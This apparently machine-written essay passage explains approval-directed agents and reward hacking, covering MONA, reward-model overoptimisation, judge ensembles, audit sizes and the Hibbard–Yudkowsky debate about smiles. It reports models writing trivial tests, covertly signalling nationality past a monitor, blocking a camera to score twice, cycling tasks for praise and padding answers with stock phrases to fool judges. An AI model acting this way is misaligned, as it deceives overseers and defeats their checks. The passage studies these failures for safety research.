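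In 2014, Paul Christiano described an approval-directed agent in *Approval directed agents*, a post on the website Arbital. The agent estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, which chooses actions for their results. If its goal is a high rating, a goal-directed agent could pursue it by changing Hugh's mind. The approval-directed agent would judge a first step towards changing Hugh's mind by how he would rate that step. He would presumably rate it badly, even if it would make him more generous later.

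The agent can still take the future into account, because Hugh can do so when he judges its actions. For example, the manager might prefer a question about the calendar to a confident promise because she foresees an angry tenant on Thursday.

### Could a single action win the approval?

Christiano claimed that his agent would not try to manipulate Hugh's ratings. Commenters on the post asked about manipulation that takes only one action, such as showing Hugh an argument that converts him to alien values, or attacking the terminal where he enters his ratings. A system that looks only one step ahead would still do these things if they raised its next rating.

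Christiano replied that his agent compares actions by the same standard. To adapt his example, suppose the assistant can open a draft with a compliment that improves the manager's mood. She would then judge every draft more generously, but in either mood she would slightly prefer the draft without the compliment.

| | Plain draft | Draft with a compliment |
|---|---|---|
| Her rating in her usual mood | 0.6 | 0.5 |
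| Her rating in a better mood | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training compares the ratings the drafts actually receive. The plain draft gets 0.6 and the compliment gets 0.7, because the compliment changes her mood before she rates it. Christiano's agent compares the two drafts within each row, so it picks the plain one whatever her mood. But this requires ratings for drafts she never saw, in moods she wasn't in. Her clicks supply only 0.6 and 0.7, so a judge fitted to them would favour the compliment.

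The comparison is harder when the action would reverse Hugh's preferences. Suppose he rates doing nothing at 0.8 and being brainwashed at 0.1, but would rate them at 0.2 and 1 after being brainwashed. The agent averages the two sets of ratings, weighted by how likely it thinks the brainwashing is. If it thinks the brainwashing is more than about 47 per cent likely, it brainwashes him, so the prediction can be self-fulfilling.

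Christiano accepted that this could happen and relied more on two other protections. One is to make each action too small to contain a whole plan for taking control. The other is to define an action's rating as the one Hugh would give if the action had not happened.

### How can the overseer keep up?

The agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and Hugh, so the less able of the two limits its decisions. At chess, it would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the ones that win. Christiano answers that Hugh needn't rate most actions himself. The agent predicts what he would say if he had hours to think about each small decision, with powerful computers and many assistants to help. The agent could also advise Hugh, or oversee a more powerful successor.

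The email assistant could also help judge its own work, with a second copy reading a draft and warning the manager about things she might miss. As with self-rewarding models, this helps only where the second copy can recognise the first one's errors. If it confirms a mistake, she may become more confident that the draft is right.

The agent also needs ratings that reflect what is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, the agent thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off 0.01, so the agent drives. Christiano suggests a severe penalty for driving onto a bridge that collapses and only a small one for needless caution. He also suggests that Hugh mark down risky choices that happen to turn out well.

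He expects rating mistakes to be fairly harmless. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the agent will probably do lazy work, and Hugh will soon notice. Kongsilp's simulated shop assistants failed in a similar way when they learned from polite thanks and stopped buying things. But a manager who sincerely likes confident promises may get an assistant that makes them, and she might not notice until tenants complain.

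### Why adding up praise goes wrong

Earlier research gave reasons to treat praise as a judgment of a single action. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether trainers expect a learner to collect as much reward as it can over time or to treat each reward as a comment on what it just did. People trained a virtual animal, first by rating isolated actions and then, in a second experiment, by rating it as it learned. The results of both experiments fitted the second account better. The virtual dog ratings that MacGlashan and colleagues collected also suggest this, since they depended on how well the dog had behaved before.

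A system trained to maximize total praise can learn to avoid finishing its task. People tend to give more praise than criticism, so the system can find a loop of actions that earns net praise and repeat it indefinitely. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the problem of "positive circuits".

Suppose the email assistant arranges boiler repairs in four steps, and the manager gives +1 for each useful step. The fourth step, confirming the visit, closes the case and leaves her nothing more to rate. The assistant could instead cancel the booking, receive −1, and start again to earn more +1 ratings.

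| Step | Finishing the case | Going round in circles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask the tenant which days suit | +1 | +1 |
| 2. Check the engineer's calendar | +1 | +1 |
| 3. Book the visit | +1 | +1 |
| 4. Confirm it, or cancel it | +1 | −1 |
| Total after one round | 4 | 2 |
| Total after three rounds | 4 (case closed) | 6 |

An assistant that tries to maximize its total approval will keep cancelling, but one that considers only the approval for its current action will confirm the visit at the fourth step, because confirming scores +1 and cancelling scores −1.

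An option in between is to use a *discount factor*, which reduces the weight of later rewards. With a factor of 0.9, the next rating counts for 90 per cent of its value and the one after it for 81 per cent. At the fourth step, confirming is then worth 1, while cancelling, going round once more and then confirming is worth −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 2.1. With a factor below about 0.74, confirming immediately is worth more. Knox and Stone similarly concluded that human rewards need heavy discounting in tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal.

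But Knox and Stone later found, in *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* (2015), that changing simple tasks so that they never end reduced the problem and sometimes solved it. In the boiler example, if a new case opened as soon as the last one closed, finishing would earn 4 points a round and cancelling only 2.

With such tasks, Knox and Stone built what they describe as the first program to learn successfully from a person's rewards while looking far ahead. Looking ahead also helped it learn the task at a higher level, so short-sightedness was a drawback even in these simple settings. But the excess of praise caused problems again when the program updated its estimates mostly for situations close to its current one.

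### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to the rewards that follow it, including those for later actions. MONA uses only the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how useful the action will be later:

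reward for this action = immediate reward + approval

The researchers wanted to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high total reward by combining steps that wouldn't earn it separately. They compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. Both methods received the same rewards, but only ordinary training passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

In the first task, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An untrained copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on a thorough set of tests that the researchers had withheld. This held over ten runs of each method. To leave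 room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which they think affected its learning in subtle ways.

The second task was to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

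Ordinary training taught the model to signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the correct decision in the data was to reject the English applicant and accept the Welsh one, and the model wrote a more negative summary for the English applicant. When the researchers changed the nationalities but kept the correct decisions the same, this model's performance fell sharply, while the model trained with MONA was unaffected.

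The monitor may not have caused the hidden signalling. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid them. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block its view with one box and then score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final results from data the original team had released. With ordinary training, a small neural network cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and did the job as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and did the job as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

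The approval in that comparison came from a policy that already behaved as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do well. Even with large errors, some settings still gave good performance without cheating, but the agent cheated again when it looked too far ahead.

Seeking approval for each action blocks good strategies that people can't foresee as well as bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. It baffled experts, who only later recognised it as brilliant. A policy trained with MONA would have struggled to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it beforehand. The researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, and recommended better monitoring first.

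MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that fits into one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Flattering the manager or making a false promise that she believes also takes only one action. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the policy can still get more reward by making the overseer think an action will turn out well. They advise developers to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately.

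### What happens when the approval depends on results?

MONA becomes more like ordinary reinforcement learning as approval depends more on what the agent achieves. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval of the summary on an actual result instead of a prediction, by having a frozen model finish each case. The policy soon learned to signal nationality through tone again, because the frozen model responded to it.

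This is a problem for anyone who wants to collect ratings a week later, when the manager knows how things turned out. If training credits a late rating to the draft, it also rewards anything in the draft that hid a problem or changed her mind during the week. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to base approval on foresight and deal with flattery in other ways. The manager can still learn from a missed visit herself and rate the next unchecked promise more strictly.

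Expert predictions don't fully solve the problem either. The overseer could use a prediction market to estimate how well an action will turn out, but traders might notice that a loan summary contains a hidden signal and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders expected it to score well.

Heath tested using a learned judge to supply the approval. One classifier estimated the chance that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance of cheating, and the difference between the two estimates was the reward. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the job as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

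This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The longest runs had about 3,000 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails to move a box into a hole has few chances to cheat. Heath also suggests that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything.

### Changing the standard or changing the person

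A system is *wireheading* when it gets its reward by tampering with whatever produces that reward. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, says that Abram Demski divided the problem into an easy and a hard part in 2018.

The easy problem is that a system built to maximise the output of a scoring rule could edit the rule. Having the system judge every plan by its current rule solves this. An email assistant that currently values correct dates would then reject a plan to edit its rule to give every draft full marks, because the edit would not make the dates more accurate.

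The hard problem is that a system built to maximise a person's rating could deceive or brainwash her. In Christiano's proposal, which has the same structure as the solution to the easy problem, the system judges each plan by what the person thinks of it now, and she would object to being brainwashed.

The solution is harder to apply when the approval comes from a person, because an AI might consider billions of plans, in terms no person understands. Nobody could read and rate them all, so the AI would need a learned substitute for the person. Demski asked what happens when the substitute's judgments differ from the person's. He also pointed out that the substitute may know too little to judge a new idea. Byrnes imagines an AI designing nanotechnology with a method its supervisor has never heard of. The supervisor can't say whether the method is promising, and neither can a good imitation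 of her.

Christiano hoped to solve these problems through iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the research programme that grew out of using AI helpers to strengthen the overseer. Byrnes doubts that IDA's algorithms would work very well, but thinks the idea of approval-directed agents may still be viable without them. He gives human pride as evidence. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval, but not by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. Although the trick would impress Hugh later, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so it feels wrong to him while he is still planning it.

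Byrnes hypothesizes that an innate reward in the brain produces this feeling, and he thinks a future AI with a similar design might have something like it. He says he doesn't know whether this leads to a safe design. He also acknowledges that Alex might still deceive Hugh if other motives were stronger.

Some readers doubted that the comparison with people helps. One argued that humans may face the same limit as the AI, since the most gifted people often go into mathematics, where others can check their work, and less often into philosophy or long-term strategy, where approval is harder to earn reliably. The same reader asked what would correct an imagined judge whose approval moved away from what is good. Another suspected that Alex stays honest because Hugh would turn against him if he discovered a deception. In that case Alex's honesty would be a long-term calculation, and he might deceive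 Hugh if he were sure of getting away with it.

Byrnes answered that some people act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. One such person would be enough to show that a brain can work this way. But a developer needs to know how to choose the imagined judge and keep it accurate, and that person's existence wouldn't show how.

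### What the judge must be able to do

The email assistant's judge has to predict the manager's considered verdict, but her clicks are mostly quick reactions. Christiano suggests imagining what an overseer would say after thinking for a few hours at a desk under normal conditions, since much longer reflection might change the overseer's priorities. To train the judge to predict that kind of verdict, the developer would need at least some drafts that the manager had considered carefully, with the calendar and the lease open.

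The judge also has to resist influence that nobody rewarded. MONA removes the incentive for a harmful strategy, but Farquhar and colleagues stress that a policy may still find one by chance. Suppose the assistant happens to write a few notes saying that dates don't matter, and the manager gradually agrees. A judge refitted to her clicks would then favour vague drafts, and training would make them more common.

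Finally, the judge needs help with drafts unlike any she has rated. In another post on Arbital, Christiano wrote that one of the most promising directions for research on such agents was keeping people informed about what their systems do. He also reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thought he was too optimistic about how well these agents would withstand errors.

As one safeguard in Christiano's original post, the agent sometimes consults the real Hugh when the stakes are high, even if it believes it already knows what he wants, because it may be wrong. The email assistant could likewise check with the manager before it promises a repair date, but only if the manager still answers.

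## Which outside checks keep a self-judging system on course?

When the manager seldom answers, the developer must decide how to use her few answers and what other evidence to collect. The usual remedies differ mainly in whether they give the system new information.

| Check | What it adds | Which gap it can narrow |
|---|---|---|
| A few verified answers | The true outcome for some outputs | All three, but only for things somebody can verify |
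| Fresh ratings | Her reaction to current drafts | Between the judge and her ratings, and between the judge then and now |
| Several judges | Other models' opinions | Between the judge and her ratings, where the judges make different mistakes |
| A limit on KL divergence | Nothing new | None, but the policy can't follow the judge's errors as far |
| Asking her when the judge is unsure | Her opinion of difficult drafts | Between the judge and her ratings |
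| Written principles | What she wants, stated in advance | Between her ratings and what she would want on reflection |

### A few verified answers

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school maths problems by asking it whether each of its solutions was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes". Its accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent, almost matching that of a copy trained on the real answers.

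When the researchers kept training the model, its accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Its solutions were full of stock phrases, such as a claim that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer many times. The researchers think the model was exploiting the judge's tendency to approve solutions.

The researchers then gave the judge the correct answers to some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had answers to 10 per cent of them, and fell only slightly when it had answers to 1 per cent. While solving the problems, the model had no information about which ones came with an answer, so it couldn't use its stock phrases only on the problems without one.

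The logarithm may partly explain why 1 per cent was nearly enough. Suppose a stock phrase raises the probability of "yes" for a wrong answer from 90 to 99 per cent, which adds about 0.1 to the reward. If the judge can see the real answer and gives "yes" a 1 in 10,000 chance, the reward is about −9.2. One such penalty in 100 problems roughly cancels what the phrase adds on the other 99.

*Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) reports similar results with a separate judge. A 350-million-parameter model collapsed when it was trained for one set of maths problems using only automatic judges. Adding a reward for correct answers to problems with an answer key prevented the collapse, and accuracy reached 42 to 47 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for training on the answer key alone.

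On harder competition problems, most of the improvement came from the judge. A small model started at 9 per cent on the 2024 problems and reached 11 per cent with 919 known answers, 16 per cent with the judge and 17 per cent with both. That test had only 30 problems, so the difference between 16 and 17 per cent means little.

This remedy suits maths because the final number is nearly all that matters. The email assistant could check every promised date against the engineer's calendar without asking the manager, which would catch an invented visit even if she liked the draft. But the check would not catch flattery. The policy could also evade the check by never mentioning dates, much as the model trained by Williams and colleagues talked users out of trips once a filter had stopped it from inventing bookings.

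The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict what a computer will show after an action such as a typed command. A second model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The first model learned to add praise for itself, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without improving the prediction.

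The team combined these scores with rule-based checks in a ratio of nine to one. Each check is a short program that marks a prediction right or wrong, so praise can't influence it. They also told the judge to require an exact match when only one output could be right, and removed everything except the prediction from the model's output before judging. They credit the checks with reducing reward hacking, but don't report how much each measure contributed.

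### Fresh ratings

No program can check whether an email is tactful, so the developer has to go back to the manager for that. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested several ways of refitting a judge. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 requests, and a 7-billion-parameter model chose between them in place of human raters. The researchers fitted a much smaller judge to these choices and trained the policy on the judge's scores.

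In the first round, policies that moved far enough from their starting model received negative scores from the simulated rater. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive scores at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained whichever method the researchers used.

Judges trained on the comparisons from every round did better than judges trained only on the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was also safer than continuing from the previous policy. A policy that had already over-optimised was hard to repair, even with a newer judge. In runs that continued from the previous policy, the average score from the simulated rater stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds.

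This is a warning for nightly training, where each day's assistant starts from the one before. If the manager's new ratings reveal a fault in the judge, the developer may have to restore an earlier version of the assistant and retrain it, as well as refit the judge.

The advice to keep all the old ratings is less certain to apply to the manager, because the simulated rater used the same standard in every round and her standard may change. She is also unlikely to make 1,000 comparisons a month.

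Writing a few reasons might be a better use of her time. Wang and colleagues found that judges often choose the right answer for bad reasons, and they looked for ways to detect this. They labelled 49 critiques as sound or flawed and asked other models to do the same. The strongest model was right about 73 per cent of the time on its own, and 92 per cent when it could compare each critique with one a person had written. A cheaper model improved from 27 to 73 per cent.

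They then trained a model to predict the results of such comparisons from a limited set of human critiques, and kept updating it as the judge changed. They report that this worked about as well as having human critiques for all the training data. So if the manager explained a few of her rejections, that could help the developer check the judge's reasoning on drafts she never reads, though it isn't clear how few explanations would be enough.

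### Several judges

An *ensemble* is a group of judges whose scores the developer combines, in the hope that the others won't share one judge's mistake. Thomas Coste and colleagues found encouraging results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a model's choices in place of human ratings. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preference data and found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not stop it.

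In one study, judges trained on the same human choices were almost equally accurate on answers like those in the data, but they disagreed much more about new answers. When two judges built on different base models each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose differently more than half the time.

Combining five judges helped most when each had its own base model, trained from scratch. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, a larger judge rated the summaries chosen by such an ensemble above the starting policy's 90 per cent of the time. The figure was 87 per cent for five judges that shared a base model and 85 per cent for a single judge.

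But every judge in the group rewarded some of the same bad habits. After the assistant was trained for helpfulness, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the human preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the judges rewarded factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

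Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the judges in an ensemble tend to disagree usefully about borderline cases, but can all be confidently wrong about answers far from anything in their training data. For example, if every judge has learned that lists are slightly better, they may all give high scores to an answer that is nothing but lists, and their agreement could be mistaken for good evidence.

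Adding judges from different companies may not keep a self-judging system on course. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of the model in training and three frozen models from other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed, because the model in training learned stock phrases that most of the judges accepted.

Suppose each of three judges accepts 10 per cent of bad drafts. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three accept only one bad draft in 1,000. But if 8 per cent of bad drafts have flaws that none of the judges can detect, all three accept just over 8 per cent of bad drafts, and training can make those drafts more common.

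Some ensembles share most of their parameters, according to the review of earlier work in *UMM-RM* (2025). This saves computing but probably also makes the members' mistakes more alike. For the email assistant, a second judge with access to the lease and the calendar would probably help more than three with access only to the draft.

A limit on KL divergence keeps the policy closer to answers the judge can score, but it also blocks improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that developers want the policy to move away from the starting model when they can be confident that the change improves it. The limit also needs a fixed starting point, because small changes can add up if the developer measures each night's change from the previous night's model. Wolf and colleagues saw this when they started each round from the previous round's policy, which was further from the original each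 time.

### When the judge is unsure

A judge can abstain from scoring a draft, as one of Kongsilp's judges did when a customer's reaction was unclear. Abstaining improves the training data only if the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

Suppose the email assistant's judge accepts 600 good drafts and 60 bad ones, so 9 per cent of the training examples are bad. If the judge drops the 100 drafts in which it has the least confidence, and 40 of them are bad, that share falls below 4 per cent. But any reasonable confidence threshold will still let some mistakes through, such as the failed flight cancellation that Kongsilp's judge accepted with near-certainty.

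The developer could instead send the uncertain drafts to the manager. Unlike abstaining, her answers would add information, and they would add it where the judge is least certain. But she would never see drafts that the judge confidently overrates. If an ensemble had sent her only the answers its members disagreed about, she might never have seen the lists.

If she is willing to answer ten questions a month, the developer might ask about five uncertain drafts and five chosen at random. He should use only the random ones to estimate how often the assistant fails, because the uncertain drafts probably contain more failures than usual.

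### Written principles

The manager could also write down rules for the assistant, such as never promising a visit that isn't in the calendar. She can do this when she has time to think, so the rules may be closer to her considered view than a click at the end of a long day.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces some human ratings with written principles. A model uses the principles to criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers. A model then uses the principles to pick the better answer in each pair, and those choices help train a judge. But people wrote the principles, and human ratings still taught the model to be helpful.

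The wording of a principle can matter a lot. Rentschler and Roberts gave models the true answer to each maths problem during training, then gave them wrong answers in the test. A model rewarded for matching the answer key had learned to justify whatever answer it was given, and so had a model whose judge was asked whether the answer was correct. For a third model, the researchers asked the judge whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, even if the answer was wrong. That model solved over 80 per cent of the test problems correctly, despite the false answers.

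In this case, a written principle worked better than a verified answer, because a copied result matches the answer key just as well as one reached by solving the problem. A developer who rewards the email assistant whenever a tenant stops complaining could run into the same problem, since some tenants stop because they have given up.

Principles can also conflict, and then somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Rentschler and Roberts added a reward for answers that the supplied text supported, whether or not they seemed true. Accuracy rose from 62 to 70 per cent on a test where the text contradicted common knowledge, but fell from 62 to 57 per cent on ordinary reading questions. In their method, a person with expert knowledge chooses both the questions and the weights.

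A simple question can work better than a detailed rubric. Shen and colleagues tested whether judges scored a correct maths solution higher than an incorrect one. On school problems, one judge did so 88 per cent of the time when asked only whether each solution was right, but about 75 per cent of the time with a rubric. The rubric was at some disadvantage because the same one covered every problem in the set. It also gave scores from 1 to 10, which made ties more likely, and ties counted as errors.

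Principles also don't prevent reward hacking. Even with a good principle like "Is the answer correct?", a model learned to get a yes for wrong answers. The policy in *Qwen-AgentWorld* sometimes raised its score by repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. If the manager's rule requires courtesy, the judge has to decide what counts as courteous, and a self-judging model's interpretation could change as it trains.

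### How many drafts to audit

The developer still needs to know how often the assistant fails. The most direct way to find out is to have someone examine a random sample of the drafts the judge accepted.

Suppose 5 per cent of accepted drafts are bad. The chance that one audited draft is good is 0.95, and the chance that *n* of them are all good is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times, or 0.95ⁿ. For 59 drafts this is just under 5 per cent, so 59 audits give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad draft. Rarer failures need many more audits:

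| Bad drafts among those accepted | Random audits needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of drafts to check is 3 divided by the failure rate the developer wants to rule out. If the developer checks 59 email drafts and all are good, they can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, but the assistant could still be sending a bad email every week.

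At two audits a week, the manager would need almost seven months to examine 59 drafts. An assistant that trained every night would have changed about 200 times by then, so her audits would cover a mixture of old versions. The developer could train it less often, or ask her to do more of the audits soon after each change.

### Correcting the judge's average

The developer can get more out of a small audit by combining it with the judge's verdicts on all the other drafts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, provide a way to do this that works even when the judge is biased. The developer measures the judge's average error on the audited drafts and subtracts it from the judge's average on the rest:

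corrected estimate = judge's average on the rest − (judge's average on the audited drafts − people's average on the audited drafts)

Suppose the judge approves 82 per cent of 10,000 drafts. People audit another 200 drafts and approve 70 per cent of them, while the judge approves 82 per cent. The judge's approval rate is 12 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate of the share of the 10,000 that people would approve is 70 per cent.

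The audit alone gives the same figure, because the judge happened to approve the same share of both groups. If the audited drafts had been better than usual, the judge might have approved 86 per cent of them and people 73 per cent. Subtracting that 13-point gap from the judge's 82 per cent would give a corrected estimate of 69 per cent, which adjusts for the better drafts in the audit.

The combination should also give a more precise estimate. Its 95 per cent margin of error is

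1.96 × √(*V*₁/200 + *V*₂/10,000)

where *V*₁ is the variance of the judge's errors and *V*₂ is the variance of its verdicts. Say the judge and the people disagree on 18 per cent of the audited drafts, or 36 of them. The judge approved 30 that people rejected and rejected 6 that people approved. *V*₁ is then 0.18 − 0.12², or about 0.166, and *V*₂ is 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.148. The margin comes to 5.7 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for the 200 human verdicts alone.

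So 10,000 automatic verdicts narrow the margin by less than a point. The gain is small because the judge and the people disagree about so many drafts that its verdict on any one of them is only a rough guide to theirs. The judge's leniency doesn't reduce the gain, because the subtraction removes it.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives a simple rule for the size of the gain. When automatic verdicts far outnumber human ones, the share of human verdicts a judge can save is roughly the square of the correlation between its verdicts and people's. The paper derives the rule for comparing two systems, such as last month's assistant and this month's, but the same reasoning applies to a single average. (This Gao is not the one who studied over-optimisation.)

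In the example, the correlation is about 0.55, and its square is 0.30. To get the full benefit, the developer has to multiply the judge's verdicts by about 0.64 in both parts of the formula, which reduces the margin to 5.3 points. The 200 audits then give the same margin as about 280 audits without the judge. With a correlation of 0.9, they would give the same margin as nearly 1,000.

The basic method assumes that the audited drafts are a random sample of all the drafts being judged. If the manager audits only the short ones, or the assistant changes after the audit, the correction may be wrong. The judge also mustn't have learned from the audited drafts, or it would look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere. A developer who uses the 200 audits to refit the judge therefore needs new audits to measure the result.

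### What the auditor can't see

The correction brings the judge's average into line with the auditor's verdicts, which can also be wrong. Suppose a tenth of the drafts the manager approves promise a visit that nobody has arranged, and she doesn't check. Then only 63 per cent of the drafts are really good, which is below the calculated range of 64 to 76 per cent. More audits of the same kind would narrow the range around the wrong figure.

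If 5 per cent of drafts are bad and the manager notices only half of the bad ones she audits, she needs 119 audits instead of 59 for a 95 per cent chance of spotting one. No number of audits will reveal a fault that she never notices. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, even people paid to be accurate missed many wrong answers. The manager would find more of the invented visits if she audited fewer drafts but checked each one against the calendar, or if she phoned a few tenants a week later to ask whether the engineer had come.

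## Can approval tell a system what is good?

Even if the manager rates every draft honestly and the judge predicts her ratings perfectly, the developer still needs to know what her approval is evidence of. She may approve of a draft because it is accurate or because it reassures her, and the assistant will eventually face a case she has never thought about. Researchers argued about this problem long before today's chatbots, in a dispute over machines that would learn from human smiles.

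### Smiles and smiley faces

In 2001, Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a way to make superintelligent machines (those far more intelligent than people) value human happiness. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones as a fixed reward, positive when people were happy and negative when they weren't. This reward would act as a frozen judge, trained on people's expressions of emotion instead of their clicks.

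Yudkowsky thought this could end in disaster. In a message that Hibbard (2003) answered in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky pointed out that a drug or vast numbers of tiny mannequins could produce the right expressions. Three years later, in a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses a story to explain a general problem with learning from examples. The US Army supposedly trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network classified 100 new photos without a mistake, then did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky says the story may not be true.

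He then imagines a system that learns from three smiles marked positive, and from frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked negative. Later it comes across a molecular smiley face. The examples fit both a rule that counts this as a smile and a rule that doesn't. Which rule is right depends only on what the person who marked the examples wanted.

The same thing happens with emails. Suppose a judge describes each draft by three yes-or-no features: whether it is warm, whether it is short and whether it names a day. That makes 8 kinds of draft and 2⁸, or 256, possible rules for sorting them into good and bad. If the manager has rated five of the kinds, three are unrated, so 2³, or 8, rules still fit all her ratings. With 20 features there are over a million kinds of draft, and she will never rate most of them. A judge can learn from a few examples only if it already favours some rules over others,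 and the rules it favours may not be the ones that match her judgment.

### Hibbard's answers, and a newer one

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine that could control the galaxy but couldn't tell a smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could easily tell them apart, and that his question was whether it would count both as smiles.

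Hibbard gave a better answer in an email, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006). He argued that people broadly agree about what counts as a human being, since otherwise they couldn't understand each other. If a machine is rewarded for classifying things as people do, a sufficiently intelligent one will learn to do so. Hibbard had also dropped the frozen judge in 2004, as he had explained ten days before the email. In his newer design, the system would keep learning to recognise happiness, and those it currently recognised as people would correct it.

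In his 2006 reply, Yudkowsky said that correction would come too late. While the system is weak, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody tells it that they don't count as smiles. Once it can make them, it will make so many that they outweigh people's frowns. In *Magical Categories* he added that the newer design would lead the system to manufacture things that resemble people agreeing with it.

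He also objected that even a system with perfect judgement, which recognised human smiles exactly as Hibbard did, could collect them by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard never accepted the argument about smiley faces and later called it moot. But in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that his system would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, which is the kind of influence that Carroll and colleagues later analysed.

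Large language models have strengthened Hibbard's side of the argument. A current chatbot will answer that a molecular smiley face isn't a happy person, even without training on that question. Some of Yudkowsky's critics conclude that he was too pessimistic. A model that has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing strongly favours the rules people use, even though many others may also fit the labels.

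This answers much of the argument from counting rules, but a system can have a concept without acting on it. The programming model that Beigi and colleagues studied recognised that its program was wrong, then submitted it because the tests would accept it. Yudkowsky's defenders say he always expected an advanced AI to understand what people want without caring about it. That is hard to reconcile with *Magical Categories*, which describes the real problem as communicating where a category's boundaries lie. Either way, training rewards whatever the judge scores highly, even if the model in training understands the task better than the judge.

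Human writing also can't settle questions that people haven't settled. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach a machine whether withdrawing life support is murder, because nobody at the time had faced such a case. A language model has learned from the modern arguments, but they support different conclusions. The email assistant might notice signs in a tenant's messages that he is becoming seriously ill. The manager may have no opinion about whether it should tell her until this happens, so the judge would have no opinion to predict.

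### One log, two managers

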